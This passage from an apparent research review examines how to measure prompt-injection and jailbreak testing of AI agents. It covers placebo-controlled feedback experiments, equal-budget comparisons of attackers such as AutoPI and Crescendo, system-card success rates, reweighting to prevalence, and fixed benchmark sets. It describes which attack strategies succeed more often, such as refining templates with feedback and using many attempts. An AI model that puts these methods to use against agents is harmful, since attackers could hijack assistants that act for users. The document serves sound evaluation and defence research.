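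The models were poor at predicting the right output for their own test inputs. On one set of problems, one model's predictions matched the output of the accepted programs only 28 percent of the time, and the other's matched 50 percent of the time. The researchers therefore ran each input on one accepted program and treated its output as correct. This shortcut is common, but it can mislead when an input breaks the problem's rules, for example by using a negative number where only positive ones are allowed. The accepted program may still print something, and a faulty program that prints something else then appears to have failed a test that is meaningless.

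To measure the damage, Liang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Generate candidate inputs and get the expected outputs from a single accepted program.
2. Choose up to three tests that catch as many as possible of one half of the faulty programs.
3. Freeze those tests and score them on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.
4. Run the frozen tests on the other accepted programs, delete any test on which the programs disagree, and score again without replacing it.

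They compared a method that makes one model call with an "evolution" method that adds six mutated versions of the first call's inputs. Let *K* be the share of faulty programs caught, with *E* for evolution and *O* for the single call. The gain inflation is

I = [K₁(E) − K₁(O)] − [Kₐ(E) − Kₐ(O)],

where K₁ is the score with one reference program and Kₐ the score after the audit. It is the part of the apparent improvement that disappears once other correct programs check the tests.

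A third method made three independent calls with the same prompt, which gave it nine candidate slots, as many as evolution had. The table gives all results in percentage points.

| Problems and model | Evolution's gain, one reference | Gain after audit | Inflation | Lead of independent calls over evolution, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 | 18.83 |
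| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 | 9.72 |
| External, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 | 10.91 |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 | 6.01 |

Between 9.46 and 14.85 points of the apparent gain came from the weak oracle. One extra accepted program was enough to remove most of it. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the deleted inputs without knowing which method had produced them. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that both reviewers would call 94 percent of the deleted inputs invalid and 4 percent valid, so the audit was mostly right to delete them.

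At equal budget, independent resampling beat mutation by 6.01 to 18.83 points. It also beat the single call by 8 to 19 points without any feedback. The mutations followed fixed rules and did not depend on which faults earlier tests had caught, so this part of the audit doesn't measure the value of feedback. It does show that generating new tests can be better than altering existing ones.

### Placebo feedback

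To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, Liang and colleagues ran a search with three rounds. In the later rounds, the model received its earlier inputs, coded labels for the faulty programs each input had caught, and labels for those still uncaught. The researchers compared this with a placebo that kept the same instructions, number of rounds, length of history and number of faults caught, but scrambled which input had caught which fault. A third arm resampled without any history.

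The table shows the percentage of faulty programs caught after the audit. The held-out problems are a further set of 138.

| Problems and model | Resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, Qwen2.5 | 23.63 | 17.38 | 17.51 | +0.13 (−1.56 to +1.80) |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 21.18 | 24.42 | 23.92 | −0.50 (−2.13 to +1.08) |
| Held-out, Qwen2.5 | 42.42 | 31.03 | 33.01 | +1.99 (+0.08 to +3.88) |
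| Held-out, Qwen3.5 | 49.91 | 54.37 | 54.66 | +0.28 (−1.41 to +2.03) |

With feedback, Qwen3.5 did 3 to 5 points better and Qwen2.5 did 6 to 9 points worse, but scrambled feedback, the placebo, had nearly the same effects. Most of the change must therefore have come from the longer prompt, the history or a general indication of progress, rather than from knowing which test caught which fault. Qwen2.5 also had trouble with the format. On the external problems, the software could read only about a quarter of its later replies, compared with around 80 percent of Qwen3.5's.

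One of the four intervals lies wholly above zero. Before the held-out experiment, the researchers set 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter. They would have declared feedback superior if the whole interval lay above +2, or equivalent to the placebo if it lay between −2 and +2. Neither model met either condition, although Qwen3.5 missed equivalence by only 0.03 points. When the researchers later matched the number of usable tests in the two arms, the Qwen2.5 difference changed from +1.99 to −0.30. Liang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of detailed feedback is unresolved, not disproved.

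The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the experiment. The researchers designed the external placebo after seeing the results of real feedback. They also lowered the required number of faulty programs for the held-out set from 20 to 18 because too few problems qualified, though they did so before running the models.

A bigger limitation for agent testing is that the feedback contained little information. The model received coded labels but never a faulty program's source code or output, so it could not determine why a fault had gone undetected. A generator that reads an email assistant's trace gets much more information. The audit gives good reason to distrust a gain measured without a placebo, but its near-zero differences do not estimate how much a trace would help.

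### Equal-cost comparisons on agents

In the AutoPI experiments, Damianakis and Psounis gave several attackers roughly as much compute as AutoPI's full search used, including compute for any earlier training. The target was an AgentDojo agent running on Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Broken on first attempt | Attempts allowed | Broken within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 42.6% | 41 | 84.1% |
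| AutoPI, refining one starting attack | No | 10.4% | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | Yes | 31.9% | 32 | 57.3% |

Climbing the Hill had the highest success rate. It writes all its attacks for a scenario before trying any of them, so its rise from 42.6 to 84.1 percent came from extra attempts alone. It was trained with feedback from other targets but used none from this agent. AutoPI started from a much weaker attack and improved by reading the agent's transcripts and a judge's diagnosis of each failure. The comparison doesn't show whether feedback during the test would also have helped Climbing the Hill.

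Neither approach achieved much against Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed starting attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios, and no attacker broke more than 6, even with hundreds of attempts.

Budgets can also change which attack looks best. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of jailbreaking chat models through a conversation, first with up to 50 exchanges and then with at most 10. Against GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81.1 to 45.9 percent, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24 percent. When the researchers also required three judges to agree, Crescendo was ahead of Chain of Attack on all four target models.

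Crescendo and X-Teaming came first or second on every model. Both write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three methods plan their messages in advance. This suggests that reading replies helps, although the methods also differ in other ways. When the researchers swapped parts between methods, the part that writes the messages made the most difference. The parts that repair a failed message or decide when to start again had moderate effects.

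The evidence from SIR is more favourable to feedback. Its library of strategies learned from failures improved attacks on new cases when attacks with and without the library each got one attempt. Xiong and colleagues also found that strategies learned by attacking Claude Opus 4.6 improved attacks on Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with at most ten attempts and no further learning. Extra attempts on the new targets cannot explain those gains.

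### When feedback should help most

Feedback helps most when the agent responds to a given email in much the same way every time. Replaying the email then adds little, and only a changed email can succeed. If the agent is erratic, a few replays will find many of the failures that feedback would.

The generator also needs information it can act on. Dingeto and Leeney found retries most useful when an attack had nearly worked but the agent used the wrong phrase or recipient, and least useful when the agent would not call the necessary tool. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), in which agents look for weaknesses in software and try to exploit them, is an extreme case of useful information. Without the results of running their code, the agents' success rate on a set of security exercises fell from 59.1 to 17.5 percent. An assistant's refusal may have dozens of possible explanations, so it gives the generator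 less to act on than a program's error message, which identifies a specific mistake.

A good starting point makes feedback more valuable. In *IterInject* (2026), a curated template without refinement reached 24.2 percent on one measure of attack success, and refining a plain request reached 18.3 percent. Refining the template reached 66.7 percent. The refined versions had more attempts as well as feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two, but it does show that the template and refinement work better together than either does alone. AutoPI's results fit this pattern. With 529 attempts each, refining AgentDojo's own attack broke 67.0 percent of scenarios, compared with 42.9 percent for a search that spread its attempts over the 132 sub-techniques in a catalogue of prompt injections. On a second benchmark, where AgentDojo's attack never worked unchanged, refining it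 broke 12 of 41 scenarios, while the broader search broke 14.

More detailed feedback can also misdirect the search. *AutoDojo* (2026) varied what an attack generator was told about its failures. On travel tasks, giving it separate results for each user task instead of a single pooled count raised the success rate from 8.6 to 15.7 percent. But when the generator was also told why each injection had failed and how the defence worked, it tended to write injections that got past the defence but no longer persuaded the agent.

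### What a placebo would look like for an agent

A placebo trial with the email assistant could have five arms: one attempt, replay, fresh attempts, placebo feedback and real feedback. The last four would each run the assistant the same number of times. In both feedback arms, the generator would receive its earlier emails, each with a record of what the assistant did after reading it, but in the placebo arm each record would come from a different email.

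Scrambling whole traces would not work, because a trace usually quotes the email that the assistant read, and the generator could detect the mismatch. The tester would have to mask the quoted text, as AutoPI already does for another purpose, or reduce each trace to the tools called, the stage reached and the verdict. All the records should come from the same user request to remain plausible. The placebo generator would still learn that, say, one email in four led the assistant to open the document, but not which emails did.

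Comparing placebo feedback with fresh attempts would then measure the effect of having a history and a rough idea of progress. The value of knowing which email caused which behaviour would be the difference between real and placebo feedback. A further placebo with invented progress could separate the effect of the history from that of the rough idea of progress. To keep lucky runs and grading errors from deciding the result, the tester should rerun each arm's chosen email several times and score it with a grader that did not guide the search.

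The trial would need to be much larger than AgentRedBench's, which had 96 scenarios and estimated the effect of adaptation to within about 12.5 percentage points either way. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so reducing it to 5 points would take about 600 scenarios, and 2 points about 3,750. Running 600 scenarios with five attempts in each of the four larger arms would take about 12,000 runs of the assistant, not counting the reruns. The largest AutoPI experiment used 305,400 runs.

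## What do failure rates from adaptive tests mean, and when is a fixed set still needed?

The failure rate from an adaptive trial depends on which tests the search selected, even if the trial is very large. If a tester reports that the email assistant failed 32 percent of the time, a reader could interpret the figure in three ways.

| Quantity | What the tester counts | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
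| Search failure rate | Failed probes, out of all probes in the search | Finding weaknesses and deciding where to look next |
| Attacker's chance of success | Attack goals reached within a stated budget, out of all goals tried | Judging resistance to a particular kind of attacker |
| Prevalence | Failures, out of a sample of ordinary uses | Estimating how many users a failure will affect |

An attack's chance of success depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against indirect prompt injection using both its automated red-teaming model, GPT-Red, and human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the people in 13 percent. A company that had used only the people would have thought GPT-5.1 much safer than it was. A real attacker may be better than either, so if the recorded successes are real, the measured rate is a lower limit on how often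 attacks could succeed.

Some risk also remains when no attack succeeds. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. After 6,000 failed attempts, Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. Even if every attempt had the same independent chance of working, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

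### From a search failure rate to prevalence

Suppose 90 percent of the assistant's ordinary uses involve only mail from people the user knows, and it fails in 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent involve mail from strangers, and it fails in 40 percent of those. Prevalence is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9 percent. An adaptive search soon finds that the assistant fails more often with strangers' mail and uses 800 of its 1,000 probes there.

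| | Share of ordinary uses | Probes | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known senders | 90% | 200 | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Strangers | 10% | 800 | 320 | 0.125 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 322 | | 49 |

The search failure rate is 32.2 percent, more than six times the prevalence. The tester can correct the rate by giving each probe a weight equal to its group's share of ordinary uses divided by that group's share of the probes. The weight is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for known senders and 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 for strangers. The weighted failures come to 49 in 1,000, or 4.9 percent, which matches the prevalence.

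The corrected figure is less precise than you would expect from 1,000 probes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 probes with known senders, because each failure among them counts 4.5 times. The standard error is about 0.66 percentage points, barely below the 0.68 points from testing 1,000 uses at random. Using about 650 probes with known senders and 350 with strangers would reduce it to 0.44, so a good split for estimating prevalence is very different from one for finding failures.

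Reweighting also assumes that the probes within each group resemble ordinary mail, but nothing makes an adaptive generator write ordinary mail. If it reworks the emails from strangers until 70 percent of them cause a failure, the same weights give an overall failure rate of 7.9 percent, even though the assistant and its users haven't changed. The weights correct for how often the search chose each group, but not for which emails it wrote within the group.

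To correct for that as well, the tester would need a weight for every individual email. The general method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that test *x* comes up in ordinary use, and q(x) the probability that the search generates it. The estimate of prevalence from *n* tests is

(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The search must have some chance of generating every kind of test that fails in ordinary use, because no weight can restore a failure that the search could never produce.

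Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to learned agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their agents drove a simulated car and controlled a simulated humanoid, and failed so rarely that random testing could miss the failures altogether. The researchers trained a predictor on weaker versions of the agents, which failed more often, and used it to choose the situations to test. After reweighting the results, they could estimate failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. They could calculate the weights because they knew how likely the simulator was to produce each situation.

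Nobody has a comparable distribution for email. A tester with access to the generator's weights could calculate q(x), but not p(x), the probability that a particular email turns up in someone's inbox. For planted attacks, p(x) also depends on what attackers decide to do, which may change when a new defence appears. Zhang and colleagues therefore present CART's rates as results of the search, not as estimates of how often the models fail in deployment. To measure prevalence, a tester would do better to run the assistant on a random sample of ordinary tasks, and use the adaptive search to learn which failures to look for.

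### Comparing two rates

Most readers want to compare one success rate with another. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make the comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. *Measurement validity* requires each measured rate to be a good estimate of its underlying quantity. To define that quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what resources and information the attacker gets.

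Huang and colleagues' comparison of two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 chat model fails the coherence condition. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for GCG, the optimised-string attack. But Generation Exploitation sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while GCG got a single reply per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful reply, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 tries, using strings from different stages of its optimisation. As a check on other methods, they sent plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 83 percent. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88 percent on that model, as graded by a different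 but probably similar judge.

A comparison can meet the coherence condition and still have invalid measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge is right on 80 percent of replies from each. The measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second. They also cite tests of one attack on two Claude models, where changing the judge reversed the ranking. The measured rates were 24 percent for Haiku and 40 percent for Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 percent with a ChatGPT judge.

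Suppose a tester runs separate adaptive searches on two identical email assistants, A and B, with the failure rates in the example above. The search on A finds a failure in strangers' mail early and uses 80 percent of its probes there. The search on B doesn't find one early and uses only 20 percent of its probes there. The search failure rates are 32.2 percent for A and 8.8 percent for B, so the tester would conclude that B is much safer.

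Success rates per goal are a better basis for comparing A and B. They estimate the chance that a given attack procedure, with a given budget, reaches a goal from a given list. The generator will write different emails for A and for B, but adapting to the target is part of the procedure. The comparison is valid only if both searches use the same generator, goals, feedback and budget, and the grader is equally accurate on both assistants. The tester also has to run each search several times, because luck in the early rounds affects all later rounds. Even then, the result describes resistance to that procedure, and A and B might rank the other way round against a different attacker.

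Rates for different kinds of failure are even harder to compare. When CART started from cases based on threat frameworks, model-identity exposure (revealing or inventing details of a model's origins) had the highest failure rate, and prompt injection had a low one. The models may be better at resisting prompt injection, or the generator may have written harder tests for model identity. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to make tests in different categories equally difficult. They make an exception for prompts drawn from real use, where a difference in rates means one failure really is more common than another.

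### A stable rate can still mislead

A tester may trust a failure rate once it stops changing. In the seven CART searches with GPT as generator, the cumulative failure rates varied widely at first, then barely changed over the last 60 cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimates had stabilised and that short runs can give misleading rates.

But the failure rates in these searches settled anywhere from 27.7 to 77.0 percent, depending on the grader. They cannot all be the target's true failure rate, and a flat curve doesn't show which of them, if any, is close to the rate a careful human grader would find. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns chance variation, from validity, which concerns systematic error. Testing more cases reduces chance variation but not systematic error.

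The flat curves are weak evidence that the searches had even settled. If the failure rate had been 7 percentage points higher in the last 60 of the 285 cases than in the earlier ones, the cumulative rate would have risen by only 1.5 points. To check whether a search has settled, a tester should plot the failure rate for the latest 60 cases alone, and then repeat the whole search.

### What system cards report

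Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The table shows the figures VentureBeat reported from the card.

| Type of task | Safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
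| Using a graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Using a graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Using a graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |

A headline writer could therefore have accurately reported any figure from 0 to 78.6 percent for Opus 4.6. With the breakdown, a buyer can pick the row closest to the intended use. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

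OpenAI, by contrast, has reported failures as a share of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update to the company's GPT-5.6 card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77 percent of indirect ones. At 3.77 percent per attempt, 200 attempts could break about 4 percent of scenarios or nearly all of them. The roughly twentyfold gap between this rate and Anthropic's 78.6 percent therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's model was twenty times safer.

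Meta, which releases its models' weights, has published results for a separate set of defences that cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 percent. VentureBeat notes that these results come from testing the defences on a public benchmark rather than testing a model in a realistic deployment.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents, as Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. To interpret such a comparison, a reader needs to know whether both models were tested on the same stored attacks or the attacker searched for new ones against each model, and how many attempts the attacker had.

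### Why testers still need fixed sets

Stored tests have a statistical advantage for comparing two versions of one agent because the tester can pair the results on each test. Suppose an old version of the assistant fails on 50 of 500 stored emails and a new version fails on 35 of the same 500, fixing 20 of the old failures and introducing 5 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 times in 1,000. If each version had instead faced its own set of 500 emails, the same failure rates of 10 and 7 percent would be weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. Separate adaptive searches write different emails for each version, so the tester cannot pair the results.

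The five new failures also show the developer what the update broke. Software engineers call this a regression test, and they often run one after every change. Stored tests are practical to run that often because they need no generator and a tester can run all 500 at once. They are also easier to reproduce than CART's searches. CART can repeat its own random choices from a stored seed, but it does not control the randomness in the models it calls, so one different reply early in a search can change every later probe.

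Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, argue for using fixed attacks to compare defences, because a comparison means little if one defence happens to face a stronger attack than another. Their benchmark gives a model the same tasks with no defence and with each of five defences. Every attack is paired with a control that has the same request but no malicious text. This exposes any defence that looks safe only because it makes the model refuse everything. The full experiment had 576 runs on two very small models.

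Attacks succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs without a defence and in 43.8 percent when markers set the untrusted text apart. The attacks were identical, so the difference was not due to a stronger attacker, but it is only 3 runs out of 48 and may be chance. A combination of filtering, access rules and markers stopped every attack.

Alpay and Alpay also record whether a defence removed the forbidden text before the model could read it. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases cut the attack success rate to 4.2 percent, but it removed the text in only 54 percent of cases. In most of the others, the model read the malicious text and did not act on it. A more persuasive attack might change that, and the benchmark leaves out adaptive and disguised attacks. A developer who knows what the model could read can therefore see that the low success rate may not last.

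Testing defences against the same fixed attacks shows only how they compare on those attacks. In the web-agent tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, SnapGuard did far better than DeAction on the fixed pages, for agents that also received a list of page elements, but slightly worse once an attacker had adapted the pages to each defence. Identical attacks are better for measuring the effect of one change to an agent. To choose a defence that attackers will study, a developer should let the same attacker adapt to each defence with the same budget.

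### Keeping a fixed set useful

Fixed sets become less useful as published cases leak into training data and models learn to refuse familiar wording. Chouldechova and colleagues use the example of test cases leaking into training data between two versions of a system to show that repeating the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison.

Testers can replenish a fixed set with attacks found by an adaptive search, as DTap and SIR did. These attacks are usually harder than stock ones, and testers can run the same ones on every agent. But keeping only the successes introduces a bias. Suppose that a search sends 1,000 emails, each with a 10 percent chance of working, and the tester keeps the 100 or so that worked. If the tester runs those again on the same assistant, only about 10 will work. A developer who ran them on a new version that was just as vulnerable would also see about 10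 successes, and would wrongly think that the update had removed 90 percent of the failures.

The tester can avoid this by running the frozen emails several times on the old version and using those results as the baseline. The set should also include emails that the old version handled safely, since otherwise the test can't reveal new failures. To compare different products, the tester should use attacks found by searching on all of them, because attacks found on one product are likely to exploit its particular weaknesses.

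If the developer also trains the new version on the frozen attacks, a good score may only show that that version has memorized them. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping training and evaluation cases separate, and testing the retrained model with held-out seeds and a new adaptive search. The frozen set shows whether the known weaknesses are gone, and the search is used to find others.

Dingeto and Leeney protect AgentRedBench by keeping its scenarios private. A developer submits an agent or a defence, and the maintainers review the request, run the tests themselves and return results within days. The developer receives overall rates and, on request, a verdict for each scenario, but never the scenarios, attack texts or traces. The maintainers withhold even the verdicts for about a fifth of the scenarios, and they rotate this held-out group with each major version. Every result carries a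 version number, and comparing results from different versions requires a rerun.

This arrangement keeps the scenarios out of public training data, but not necessarily away from the companies whose models are being tested. Dingeto and Leeney ran their tests through the providers' ordinary commercial interfaces, so the text passed through those companies' systems. A team can also tune its defence to the scores it receives. The rules limit each team to three leaderboard entries at a time, which protects against this less than a limit on submissions would.

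Outsiders cannot check the closed scenarios for mistakes. In an earlier revision, twelve scenarios referred to items that did not exist in the simulated services. Some agents reported the item missing and others invented a substitute, which affected the verdicts. Dingeto and Leeney found and rewrote these scenarios, and scores shifted by no more than 3 points. However, users of the benchmark have to trust Dingeto and Leeney to catch any further errors. The written policy is also inconsistent, because one part rules out ever removing scenarios in new versions and another allows major versions to retire them.

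Each version of AgentRedBench keeps the user's request and the rule for success the same, but the attacking model writes new text for every run. Two agents tested on the same version therefore face the same attacker and goals but different attacks. This is suitable for comparing how well they resist that attacker. A developer checking whether a small update broke something would still want a private set of stored attacks, with identical text each time.

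### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a failure rate, and judge whether to compare it with another, if the report states:

- *The quantity*: what the tester counted as a failure, and whether the rate is a share of probes, attack goals or ordinary uses.
- *The target*: the exact model version, its tools and type of task, and which safeguards were on.
- *The cases*: where the seeds or stored tests came from, whether they were public, and which model, if any, the tester used to filter them.
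- *The attacker*: the generator, the feedback it received and what it knew about the defence.
- *The budget*: the attempts allowed per goal and the computing used, with success rates at several numbers of attempts, including one.
- *The graders*: which one guided the search, which one produced the reported score, and the error rates of the scoring grader on each target.
- *The uncertainty*: the number of independent searches or repeated runs, and how much their results varied.
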